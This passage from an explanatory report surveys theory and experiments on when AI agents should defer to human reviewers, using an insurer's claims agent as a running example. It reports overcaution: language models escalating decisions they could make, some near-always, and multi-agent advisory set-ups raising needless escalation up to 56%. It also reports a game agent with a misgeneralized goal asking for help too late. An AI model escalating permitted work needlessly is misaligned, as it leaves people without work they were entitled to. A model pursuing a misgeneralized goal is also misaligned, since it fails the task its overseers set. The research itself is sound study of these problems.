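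For the insurer, the new data are the claims waiting in the queue. The agent could collect a day's flood claims and work out which to reject before settling the others. If customers can't wait, it could run the same check each night and flag settlements it has already made. That might reveal a problem early, but it wouldn't recover the money already paid.

### The price of not knowing what changed

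The number of examples a learner needs depends on how flexible its rules are. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2, because given three points, no interval can contain the outer two and leave out the middle one.

If P and Q are the same, the error rate falls roughly in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of labelled examples. Goldwasser and colleagues' error bound for PQ learning falls only in proportion to √(d/n). With d = 2 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, d/n is 0.02% and √(d/n) is 1.4%. Halving the second figure takes four times as much data.

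They prove that no algorithm can do better in general, using a construction that we can apply to faulty parts. Suppose ordinary claims involve 80,000 part numbers equally often, and exactly two of the parts are faulty. Flood claims involve only 400 of these numbers, equally often, and both faulty parts are among them. After 10,000 ordinary claims, the agent will have seen about 47 of the 400 parts. It has two options for the other 353:

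- If it rejects them, it rejects 0.44% of ordinary claims.
- If it treats them as sound, it will on average miss 1.77 faulty parts and get 0.44% of flood claims wrong.

Mixing the two options doesn't reduce the total. More unlabelled flood claims don't reduce it either, because they show which parts occur but not which are faulty. If the agent had to handle only ordinary claims, it would make an error in about one claim in 45,000 by treating every unseen part as sound.

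In a second paper, Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, avoid this limit by putting a price on abstention, as Chow did. They set the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of an abstention at α. Their algorithm considers every rule that fits the old data, calculates what each would cost if it were true, and chooses the abstentions that make the worst of these costs as low as possible. It doesn't separately limit rejections on ordinary cases. The expected cost per new case is at most

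α × (total variation distance) + 2d × log₂(3n)/n.

The first term reflects the shift, and the second is the usual one for learning from limited data. At the insurer's costs, α is 0.1. For a problem with d = 2, n = 10,000 and a distance of 0.5, the bound is 0.056 of the cost of an error per claim, or the cost of 560 reviews per 1,000 claims. With no overlap, it rises to the cost of about 1,060 reviews, slightly more than reviewing every claim, so a bad shift can cost the insurer its savings but little more.

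The algorithm achieves this even when P and Q are unknown. It also works against an adversary who alters some of the new cases, provided the correct answers still follow the true rule. If fraudsters altered 5% of claims, the first term would be the cost of reviewing 5% of claims, even though the insurer wouldn't know which ones had been altered.

The insurer's actual cost on flood claims is 790 after recalibration, well above 560. The formula doesn't cover the insurer's case for two reasons. The distance between full claim files may be close to 1. These bounds also require some available rule to be right every time, and the agent gets some claims wrong at every level of confidence.

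### When no rule is perfect

When no rule is perfect, the guarantees are much weaker. Suppose the best available rule has error rate η on both old and new cases. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner, however much data it has, can guarantee that its rejection rate on P and error rate on Q add up to less than √(η/8). If η were 3.55%, the agent's error rate on ordinary claims, that limit would be about 6.7%.

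*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes how a designer can trade errors against rejections. Let λ be the lowest combined error that any single rule achieves on old and new cases. The method's error rate is proportional to λ/η and its rejection rate is proportional to η, where the designer now chooses η. If λ is 1%, and ignoring constants, the designer could have 10% errors with 10% rejections, or 5% errors with 20% rejections.

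The same paper connects PQ learning to a cruder approach, in which a system accepts or rejects a whole batch of new cases. It shows that an efficient method for this approach can be turned into one that decides case by case. Deciding case by case can reduce human review, because an insurer with an all-or-nothing system would need people to review every claim on any day when the batch failed the test.

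Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that earlier efficient methods could reject an entire batch even when the total variation distance between the training and test distributions was far smaller than the error the user was willing to accept. Their method can tolerate a distance about as large as that error. It removes regions where nearly all the points are outliers, so it discards few ordinary cases.

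The same technique gave them the first reasonably fast PQ learners for several simple kinds of rule. For flat boundaries between two categories, with training data that follow a bell curve, the running time of earlier PQ methods grew exponentially with some power of the number of features. Theirs grows only as a fixed power of that number, for any given error limit. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) continues work on such cases by fitting a polynomial to the training data and then filtering the new cases. Large language models are far outside the range of these results, because their d would be enormous and nobody can search through all the models that fit their training data.

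### Agents that can stop partway

An agent's decisions also affect which situations it meets next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to agents that learn by copying an expert. The agent has records of what the expert saw and did at each step in the training environment, but only of what the expert saw in the new environment. A self-driving car, for example, might learn from dashcam footage and steering records, then have only dashcam footage from a new city.

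The agent needs two things: a policy, which chooses its actions, and a stopping time, which is a rule for when to stop. At each step the rule may use everything that has happened so far, but nothing that happens later. Goel and colleagues set two requirements:

- *Completeness*: in the training environment, the agent rarely stops before the end of a task.
- *Soundness*: in the new environment, the agent's expected cost up to the point where it stops is at most slightly higher than the expert's would be under the same stopping rule.

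An agent that always stops at once is sound but useless, and one that never stops is complete but may be dangerous.

The obvious approach, running Rejectron separately for each step, takes a lot of data. In a 50-step task, the agent has 50 chances to stop needlessly or make a mistake. To keep the total chance of failure to 1%, it has to keep the chance at each step to about 0.02%. The data required grow with the inverse square of the permitted error, so the agent needs about 2,500 times as many demonstrations as it would for a single decision.

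Goel and colleagues' algorithm, SeqRejectron, avoids this by checking the whole run. It starts with all the policies that match the expert's recorded actions and picks one for the agent to follow. It then picks a small set of others, called validators. The agent stops at the first step where any validator would take a different action.

The danger is that the agent departs from what the expert would do before any validator disagrees with it. A few validators are enough to make this unlikely. Suppose you draw 100 policies at random from the same pool, use 99 as validators and treat the last as the expert. On any run, each of the 100 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the agent. The chance that the expert disagrees before any of the 99 validators does is therefore at most 1%, however many steps the task has.

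The real expert isn't a random draw, but the minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, shows that some way of choosing validator sets at random works equally well against every policy in the pool, including the expert's. The algorithm finds this method by checking where the policies would disagree on the runs recorded in the new environment.

Longer tasks then need no more demonstrations than shorter ones, provided that the agent uses the same policy at every step instead of learning a separate one for each, and that the total damage it can do doesn't grow with the length of the task. If every extra step can do further damage, longer tasks again need more demonstrations.

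This version assumes that a policy always takes the same action in the same situation. Agents built on language models usually choose with some randomness, and two such policies may differ slightly at every step without ever clearly disagreeing. SeqRejectron handles such policies by adding up the differences and stopping when the total passes a threshold. This requires much more data. Goel and colleagues prove that halving the permitted error requires at least eight times as many demonstrations in the worst case, even for a single decision, and their guarantee may require 32 times as many.

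The researchers tested a simplified version on a simulated moon lander. The agent learned from 30 landings without wind, then faced wind and a stronger initial push. With only three validators and a suitable threshold, it almost never handed over control in calm conditions but often did in wind. With a higher threshold, it handed over later and less often, and its results worsened towards those of an agent that never asks for help.

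None of this guarantees that the agent will finish many tasks in the new environment. The bound on how often it stops there is the total variation distance between the expert's complete runs in the two environments, plus small terms that shrink with more data and an allowance for the agent's own actions leading it astray before it stops. This distance can be large even when each step has changed little. If each step independently has a 2% chance of showing something that never occurs in training, then 64% of 50-step runs contain at least one such step. The agent could stop in all of those runs without exceeding the bound.

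The method also needs the expert to have worked in the new environment already. On the first day of a flood, an insurer has a queue of claims but no record of an experienced adjuster handling such claims from start to finish. An agent that instead asks a mentor as it goes along doesn't need those records in advance.

### When stopping does harm

The soundness requirement doesn't cover what happens after the agent stops. An expert driver who is halfway past a lorry is safe as long as they finish overtaking. An agent that copied the driver up to that point and then stopped in the road would still count as sound, because its costs so far match the driver's. Goel and colleagues describe a car trained on dry roads that meets a blizzard and safely pulls over, which is possible only if there is somewhere to pull over.

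They therefore also analyse a version in which the expert takes control when the agent stops, and the cost covers the whole task. This rules out an agent that often leaves the expert in an unrecoverable situation. When the expert's own results vary little, the guarantee even improves faster with more data than the one that ignores what happens after the agent stops. But this guarantee assumes that the expert takes over immediately and performs as well as if they had been in control from the start. A driver who hasn't been watching the road can't do that, and a reviewer may take hours to reply.

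The cost rule shows how such a delay changes the decision. Suppose the claims agent cancels a booking at one garage to move the car to another, then becomes unsure about the second. If it stops, the car stays wet until someone replies, and that delay costs as much as 4 reviews. Deferring therefore costs 5 instead of 1, while a mistake still costs 10, so the confidence the agent needs to proceed falls from 90% to 50%. An agent that is 70% confident should ask before it cancels the booking, but carry on if it has already cancelled.

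SeqRejectron doesn't make this distinction, because it stops when the validators disagree, even if that is a bad moment to stop. A designer would have to add a check before each action that is hard to undo or to leave half finished. The check would have to cover both whether the next step is right and whether the agent is likely to need help in the steps that follow.

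## Whether the deferral rate falls as the human answers

When an agent defers, the person who makes the decision, called the mentor in learning theory, also shows the agent what it should have done. If the agent learns from each answer, it should need to ask less often over time. The theory of online learning, in which cases arrive one at a time and the agent learns as it works, shows when this happens and how long it can take.

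### Learning without a single mistake

The strictest version is the learning framework in *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008). For each case, the agent either answers, or says "I don't know" and then sees the correct answer. One wrong answer makes the whole run a failure, and the number of times the agent says "I don't know" must stay below a fixed limit, however long the run lasts.

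Their most general method starts with a list of every rule that could be true. If all the rules on the list give the same answer, the agent gives that answer. If they disagree, the agent asks, then removes the rules that were wrong. Each question removes at least one rule, so the number of questions is at most one less than the number of rules. In their example, a bar has one regular who starts fights and another who prevents them, and the owner wants to predict whether a fight will break out based on which regulars are present. With 20 regulars, there are over a million possible groups but only 380 possible rules, one for each pair of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the agent needs at most 379 questions.

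Unlike Rejectron, the PQ learning algorithm, this method needs no batch of new cases in advance, because the mentor answers questions as cases arrive. If the true rule is on the list and doesn't change, the limit on questions holds under any shift in the inputs, even if an adversary chooses the cases.

The limit can be very high, though. Suppose the insurer knows that exactly one of 1,024 garages sends false invoices. An agent that is not allowed to make mistakes has to ask about each new garage until it finds the dishonest one, which could take 1,023 questions. An agent that trusted every garage would make one mistake and then know which garage was dishonest. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes "knows what it knows" learning as the case in which a mistake has infinite cost and an abstention a finite one. Under the cost rule, an infinite cost for mistakes means a threshold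 of 100%.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, worked out how much allowing a few mistakes reduces the number of questions an agent must ask. Suppose there are a million possible rules and the agent may make one mistake. For each case, it counts how many of the remaining rules give each answer. If fewer than 1,000 are in the minority, it goes with the majority. If the majority is wrong, fewer than 1,000 rules are left, and the agent can finish with fewer than 1,000 questions. If the minority is larger, the agent asks, and the answer removes at least 1,000 rules, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. The total is at most about 2,000 questions, and adjusting the cutoff along the way reduces this limit to about 1,414.

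With k permitted mistakes and |H| possible rules, the limit is (k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k+1)) questions. The last column below adds 10 reviews for each mistake, because the insurer counts one mistake as equal to 10 reviews.

| Mistakes allowed | Most questions needed, for a million rules | Highest total cost, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,414 | 1,424 |
| 2 | 300 | 320 |
| 5 | 60 | 110 |
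| 20 | 0 | 200 |

Even if a mistake cost as much as 1,000 reviews, the insurer would do best to allow two.

These figures assume that the agent finds out the right answer whether or not it asked. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) notes that some later work on the same trade-off also needs this assumption. The insurer's agent usually learns nothing about the claims it settles alone. The same paper gives the best balanced result for learners that get feedback only by asking. Over T decisions, their questions and their mistakes beyond those of the best available rule both grow in proportion to T^(2/3), which is 10,000 of each in a million decisions, ignoring constants.

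### When one mistake can be final

An extra error rate of 1% may be acceptable if each error is as bad as 10 reviews, but not if a single error could destroy the only copy of a company's records. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study the second case in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They call any irreparable harm a "catastrophe," including a serious medical error or a crashed vehicle.

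In the model, the payoff of a decision is the probability that it causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying these payoffs gives the chance of completing the whole run without a catastrophe, so small risks accumulate. With a risk of 0.1% per decision, the chance of getting through 1,000 decisions is about 37%.

At each step the agent either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality people can observe whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the run minus its own. The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as runs get longer.

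The agent also needs some reason to think that an answer about one case applies to another. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that taking the mentor's action for case x′ in case x changes the payoff by at most a constant L times the distance between the two cases.

Under this assumption alone, if an agent's query rate tends to zero, its worst-case regret provably tends to 1. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly fails to avoid a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

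The proof builds a setting in which the human's answer about one small range of cases doesn't help the agent in the next. In this setting, L is 1, the agent has two possible actions, and each case is a number between 0 and 1, all equally likely. The range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which action is safe throughout it. The other action is safe at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle, where it has a 0.005% risk of catastrophe. Since both actions are safe at every edge, the safe action can switch between neighbouring sections without violating local generalization.

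If the agent makes a million decisions and asks 1,000 questions, it can find the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, which contain about 900,000 of its decisions, and it guesses wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess carries an average 0.0025% risk of catastrophe, so after 450,000 of them the agent has about one chance in 77,000 of having avoided one.

The construction must have more sections than questions, so that the agent has to guess, but far fewer sections than decisions. With a million sections, the wrong action would be so close to safe that even an agent that guessed every time would have a total risk of only about 12%. If the query rate tends to zero, some number of sections meets both conditions whenever the run is long enough.

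### Asking when no answered case is close

The mentor in that proof follows a rule with no pattern, and the rule gets more complicated as runs get longer. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless.

In one version of this, the class has a finite VC dimension, the measure of flexibility used in PQ learning, and the cases must not be too concentrated in any small region, though their distribution can change at every step. In the other, an adversary can choose each case exactly, but the class must meet the much stricter condition of having a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. For example, the class of rules that write off every car above some unknown repair cost has a VC dimension of 1. Its Littlestone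 dimension is infinite if costs can take any value, because the adversary can always pick another claim between the most expensive known repair and the cheapest known write-off.

The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, and at each step it does the following:

1. With a fixed probability, it asks the mentor whatever the case looks like, and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
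2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random, favouring those with high weights, and looks at the action this policy proposes.
3. It searches its record of answered cases for the nearest one in which the mentor chose that same action. If even that case is too far away, it asks and adds the answer to the record. If not, it takes the action.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits the damage from each one. The agent could still take the wrong action in a familiar case, but only one that the mentor once chose in a very similar case, so by local generalization it can't be much more dangerous than it was then. With suitable settings, the number of mistakes multiplied by the most damage a single mistake can do tends to zero.

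The number of questions is at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a case. Dividing by T gives a query rate of T^(−1/(4n+2)). Over a million decisions, which would take the insurer nearly three years, this rate is about 10% when n is 1 and about 72% when n is 10, ignoring constants and logarithms. By the same calculation, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe over the whole run is at most 1% with one feature and at most 52% with ten, and the second limit is too high to give much assurance.

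The rates are high because a space with many features is hard to cover with answered cases. Covering each tenth of one feature's range takes 10 answered cases, while covering every combination of tenths across ten features takes 10 billion.

The formula gives an upper bound on the number of questions needed, so a better algorithm might need far fewer. This algorithm does ask that often, however, because with the settings used in the theorem, the random questions in step 1 alone make up 10% or 72% of decisions. The designer fixes that rate at the start based on the planned number of decisions, and it does not fall during a run. Only the questions about unfamiliar cases become rarer as the mentor answers.

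### Actions that can't be undone

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of questions the agent asks and extend the result to agents whose actions determine what they face next. In their simplest example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can't ask for help can't tell which is which before trying one, and it can't undo that choice.

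Much of the earlier theory avoids this problem by comparing the agent only with what a good policy would do from the agent's current position. By that standard, an agent that has already chosen the bad action performs perfectly, because nothing it does afterward makes any difference. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point.

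The agent again follows a learned policy and asks the mentor when the current situation is not close to any the mentor has already answered. The researchers assume that taking the mentor's action for a similar situation leads to a similar range of next situations. If the agent rarely departs from this safe behaviour, the situations it reaches and the reward it earns stay close to the mentor's. They prove that the average shortfall in reward per decision and the query rate both tend to zero, even with infinitely many possible situations and no chance to start again.

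| Features per case (n) | Query rate over a million decisions, 2024 bound | Query rate over a million decisions, 2025 bound | Run length at which the 2025 bound reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 10 thousand decisions |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 53% | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 10^22 |

These figures also ignore constants and logarithms. Part of the saving comes from accepting more risk. With one feature, the limit on the extra risk of catastrophe rises from 1% to 3%. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They expect that starting the agent with a set of past cases could improve the bounds significantly, since the agent currently has to learn everything by asking questions. An insurer has plenty of past claims, although few may involve floods.

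In practice, the algorithm needs a perfect measure of the distance between cases, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and existing detectors are far from perfect. It also has to keep a list of candidate policies that can become very large. For the 2024 algorithm, a million decisions with one feature and a VC dimension of 2 could require up to 170 billion policies.

### Agents that plan for the worst

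Another line of work uses the agent's beliefs about how the world works instead of distances. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that assigns probabilities to a very large set of world-models and updates them from experience. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches, say, 95%, then chooses the plan whose worst result across those models is best. It tends to ask a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than this plan, and it always asks when every plan could end with no reward.

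"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that the probability of the agent asking its mentor for help tends to zero, and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will also probably never be the first to cause any event within a broad class. One of its world-models agrees with everything seen so far but predicts zero reward forever once the event occurs. Experience can't refute that model until the event happens, so the agent keeps avoiding the event, even if nobody has defined it in advance.

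However, the result doesn't establish how quickly deferral falls, so the agent might ask about nearly all of its first million decisions. The calculations are also intractable except with very simple sets of models.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a later version that only imitates the mentor. The agent considers several plausible models of what the mentor would do, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It asks the mentor with the remaining probability. If one model assigns 70% to a repair and 30% to a write-off, and another assigns 50% to each, the agent orders a repair with probability 50%, orders a write-off with probability 30%, and asks with probability 20%. As the models' predictions converge, it asks less.

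The researchers prove that the cubes of the agent's probabilities of asking at each step have a finite expected sum. The agent may therefore keep asking forever, but less and less often. In a simulation, it learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million models of the mentor. It asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or 1.5%, and no client left in any of 20 runs. No client wanted a restaurant in five steps out of eight, so the agent asked on about 4% of the steps that required a choice. If all the models started out equally likely, the theorem's limit on the sum would be around 10^50 for this simulation, which would have allowed a question at every step. Limits of this kind can be far above what an agent needs on an easy problem.

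Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, add a rate to the Bayesian approach. Their agent considers very large losses possible but has received only good rewards, so it comes to expect that trying anything new risks a large loss for little gain. It hands control to a mentor when its predicted reward falls too low. It also defers at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, to learn what the mentor knows. Over T steps, the number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3).

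At the millionth step, the chance of a random hand-over is 1%, but each hand-over leaves the mentor in control for a stretch whose length depends on how far ahead the agent plans. If the agent plans about 100 steps ahead, the formula gives stretches of about 230 steps, with an average of about 100 steps between them. The mentor would still control about 70% of the steps.

### What the theory assumes about the mentor

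All of these results rely on a mentor who answers every question immediately. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent with no mentor. It can either do nothing, which is safe but earns zero and teaches it nothing, or follow an existing policy, which works well on familiar cases but could do unlimited damage elsewhere. If cases come from one fixed distribution, the agent can still learn by acting only where the possible harm is limited. But they prove that if every case is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee an average loss that tends to zero. The agent can't find out whether acting is safe without risking a disaster that outweighs everything it could gain, so it should abstain every time. An agent whose requests go unanswered is in the same position, so there is no reason to expect its deferral rate to fall.

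The theory also assumes that the mentor's answers don't get worse as the number of questions grows, which is unrealistic for a tired or busy reviewer. Questions about unfamiliar cases come in bursts, at the start and after each distribution shift, so reviewers would get the most requests when they are least familiar with the work.

The rate may not fall much if the setting keeps changing. An insurer that moves from dents to floods, then to hail and electric cars, keeps giving its agent unfamiliar cases. In both papers by Plaut and colleagues, part of the limit on the agent's questions grows with the greatest distance between any two cases, raised to the power of the number of features. With ten features, doubling that distance multiplies this part by 1,024.

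A change in the mentor's policy is a form of concept shift, so the agent sees no unfamiliar inputs that would signal the change. Both of these algorithms assume that the mentor always chooses the same action in the same case, which would not hold if two reviewers disagreed or one changed their mind. Cohen and colleagues allow the mentor to act partly at random and to change over time, but only in ways that one of the agent's models already describes.

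Suppose the insurer lowers its write-off limit after the agent has learned the old one. A "knows what it knows" agent with one rule left on its list never asks again, so it would apply the old limit indefinitely. The two algorithms that ask random questions would receive some answers that contradict that limit. At the 3% rate in the table, the insurer's agent would ask about 32 random claims a day. But neither algorithm removes old answers from its record of familiar cases, so between those questions it could still settle claims by the old limit.

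## How often agents defer in experiments and in use

The limits from learning theory concern algorithms that almost nobody runs. Researchers have studied how often working agents ask for help, and whether they ask at the right time, by changing the agents' surroundings and counting the requests. Companies that run agents also publish some figures, but these are per step, turn, session or mile, and few separate familiar work from unfamiliar work.

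### A game agent that asked too late

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it on 1,000 levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent had learned to run to the right instead of getting the coin, so it often jumped over the coin and kept going. This fault is called goal misgeneralization, and it occurs when the goal an agent learns matches the intended one in training but not afterwards. Another agent, trained on the new levels, stood in for the human mentor and chose the move whenever the first agent asked for help.

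The agent asked for help when its confidence in its next move fell below a threshold, and the researchers tried five ways to measure that confidence. They set the thresholds using confidence scores from the training levels. One threshold, for example, was the value that 20% of those scores fell below. With that threshold, the agent asked on close to 20% of steps in the new levels, and the other thresholds matched their training rates just as closely. The shift ruined the agent's performance but barely changed how often it asked, so an alarm based on its deferral rate would have detected almost nothing.

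Asking still helped the agent reach the coin more often than it did alone, even when it asked very rarely, and the five measures worked about equally well. But it made most of its requests after reaching the right-hand wall, where the coin used to be, and rarely asked when it encountered the coin itself.

An agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step, did better than one that made the same number of requests but used its confidence to decide when to ask. The researchers suspect this is because random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the mistake. They also tried Deep SVDD, a program that learns to spot unusual inputs. It did better than the confidence measures, but only about as well as asking at random.

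To see how much room there was for improvement, they trained two rules for asking directly on the new levels, which a designer normally couldn't do. Both rules did far better than all the other methods. One took the screen as input and asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other took only the agent's internal representation of the screen and asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where a well-chosen jump often led to the coin.

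Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation leaves out the coin. In training, running to the right was enough to earn the reward, so the agent didn't need to track the coin. A confidence score calculated from that representation can't fall when the coin is in the wrong place.

### Choosing a rule before the expert arrives

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments: 3 grid puzzles, 11 video games and 5 robot-arm tasks. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, tests rules for when an agent should hand control to an expert and when it should take control back. The agent trains alone and meets the expert only in the test, where the tasks have also changed, for instance to larger mazes or blocks of new colours. The researchers tested 23 methods and more than 2,600 individual rules.

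The designer therefore has to choose a threshold without access to either the expert or the new tasks. Danesh and colleagues train a weaker version of the agent on fewer tasks, use the original agent as the expert, and find which rule works best for that pair on the training tasks. The weaker version should do about as badly as the agent will on the new tasks, so the designer needs a rough idea of how badly that is.

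The score subtracts a penalty for every step the expert controls. The researchers varied this penalty from zero to the expert's average reward per step. At the maximum, an agent that always hands over control scores roughly zero. In 14 of the 19 environments, the best score came from a method that used the rehearsal. In the other five, a fixed rule did best: always ask, never ask, or toss a coin at every step.

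No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, with a probability chosen in the rehearsal, again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Simple confidence scores beat Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, although Deep SVDD had done better in CoinRun with a moving coin. A designer therefore can't tell from results in one environment which signal will work in another.

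Scores barely rose in most environments when Danesh and colleagues picked the best rule using the real test conditions instead of the rehearsal, but training new rules on the test tasks with the expert present raised scores substantially in 10 of the 19. A threshold on a single number seems too simple to capture when help is useful. The trained rules also did better in 15 environments when given the raw scene as well as the agent's internal signals, which is consistent with the missing-coin example.

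Both studies measure a real distribution shift and count requests per step. Their experts are programs that answer at once and never tire, and their agents are small networks, so the rates are weak evidence about agents built on language models. The random baseline is still worth copying, because if a deferral rule does no better than random requests at the same rate, the agent is not choosing well when to defer.

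### The thresholds that language models set for themselves

DiSorbo and Ju measured the threshold at which language models escalate when left to decide for themselves. They used records of human decisions on four subjects: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers found a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. As a side check, they used a fifth set on whom a driverless car should save in an accident, and the models escalated those dilemmas between 68% and 100% of the time.

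Each model predicted the human's decision, then saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. The prompt included a hint about accuracy, such as that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. DiSorbo and Ju compared cases with different hints to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column below applies the cost rule in reverse to show how bad an error would have to be for that threshold to be right.

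| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its decisions even if it were always right. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicts its threshold, and the thresholds of the two GPT-5 models differ by 38 points.

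If the insurer's agent applied GPT-5-mini's threshold strictly, it would settle all 1,000 flood claims itself, including the 400 at 60% confidence. It would make 269 errors, at a cost of 2,690. With a threshold over 100%, it would send every claim to the reviewer, at a cost of 1,000. Switching models could therefore move the deferral rate from 0% to 100%, even if the insurer kept the same instructions.

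The researchers also removed the hint and recorded how often each model escalated. They then found the hinted accuracy that had produced the same escalation rate and treated it as the model's belief about its own accuracy. The models' average beliefs ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations, or 66%. GPT-5-mini's average belief of 80% was close to its accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions its belief ranged from 38 points too low, on loans, to 27 points too high, on toxic comments.

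A model's confidence didn't predict its threshold for acting. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimates of its own accuracy but also had one of the highest thresholds. An operator who sees only that an agent defers often therefore can't tell whether its confidence is low or its threshold is close to certainty, and these two faults need different fixes.

DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the behaviour of two models. They told the models that a wrong decision costs four times as much as an escalation, which makes 75% the right threshold, and gave them more room to reason. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

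| Change to the set-up | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| State the cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Allow more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

With more reasoning but no stated cost, Qwen3.5-9B made better predictions but also escalated less, so it gained nothing overall.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the hint and apply the cost rule to it. Afterwards, the model made the right choice in nearly every test at cost ratios from 2 to 50, including on the film data, which it hadn't seen in training.

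This success depends on the hint. Without it, the share of right choices fell to about 84% on the two data sets tested, because the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. A made-up figure in that range still leads to the right choice if the cost of an error is very low or very high. But when an error cost four times as much as an escalation, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. It had learned to apply the cost rule but not to estimate p. After a distribution shift, nobody knows what accuracy to put in the hint, so the trained model lacks an input it needs.

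All these rates are per decision, and the study doesn't measure distribution shift. The film data come from a new subject, but the hint gave the model the expected accuracy of its prediction.

### Teams that pass decisions upward

Some systems have several agents discuss a decision before one of them makes it. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tested whether this discussion leads agents to escalate decisions they should make themselves. Its 600 scenarios are based on real reports, such as investigations of aviation accidents. In each scenario, a supervisor or colleague makes a request, and the agent must comply, refuse, or escalate to a higher authority or a formal review. Each of these three responses is the correct one in about a third of cases. Every request comes in four wordings, one neutral and three that add urgency, authority or social pressure, which makes 2,400 cases.

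The table shows averages over eight models. Needless escalations are given as a share of the cases where the model should have complied or refused.

| Arrangement | Needless escalations | Right answers, all cases |
|---|---|---|
| One agent decides alone | 3.8% | 59.1% |
| One adviser, then a final decision | 15.8% | 59.9% |
| Three advisers, then a final decision | 28.3% | 55.5% |

The single adviser considered policy, hidden harm and the need for oversight together. With three advisers, each considered one of these, and they could revise their views if they disagreed. Dividing the same questions among three advisers nearly doubled needless escalations and made the answers slightly worse. Needless escalations rose most for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 7% when it decided alone to 56% with three advisers.

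Part of the cause is how the final agent treats a lone dissenter. Mistral Small escalated 69.8% of the time when only one adviser recommended it, but complied 0.2% of the time when only one adviser recommended complying. Removing the oversight adviser cut needless escalations by Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, from 41.9% to 22.7%.

All three advisers were told to look for reasons not to comply, so a team with other roles might escalate less. A low rate of needless escalation isn't always a good sign, since two small models that never escalated needlessly when they decided alone gave the right answer in only 41% and 44% of cases. Sheshanarayana and Magar also reworded the scenarios without changing the facts, though they didn't measure a distribution shift. The average share of scenarios in which a model gave the same answer to all four wordings fell from 83.9% for single agents to 72.6% with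 three advisers.

### Coding agents at a dead end

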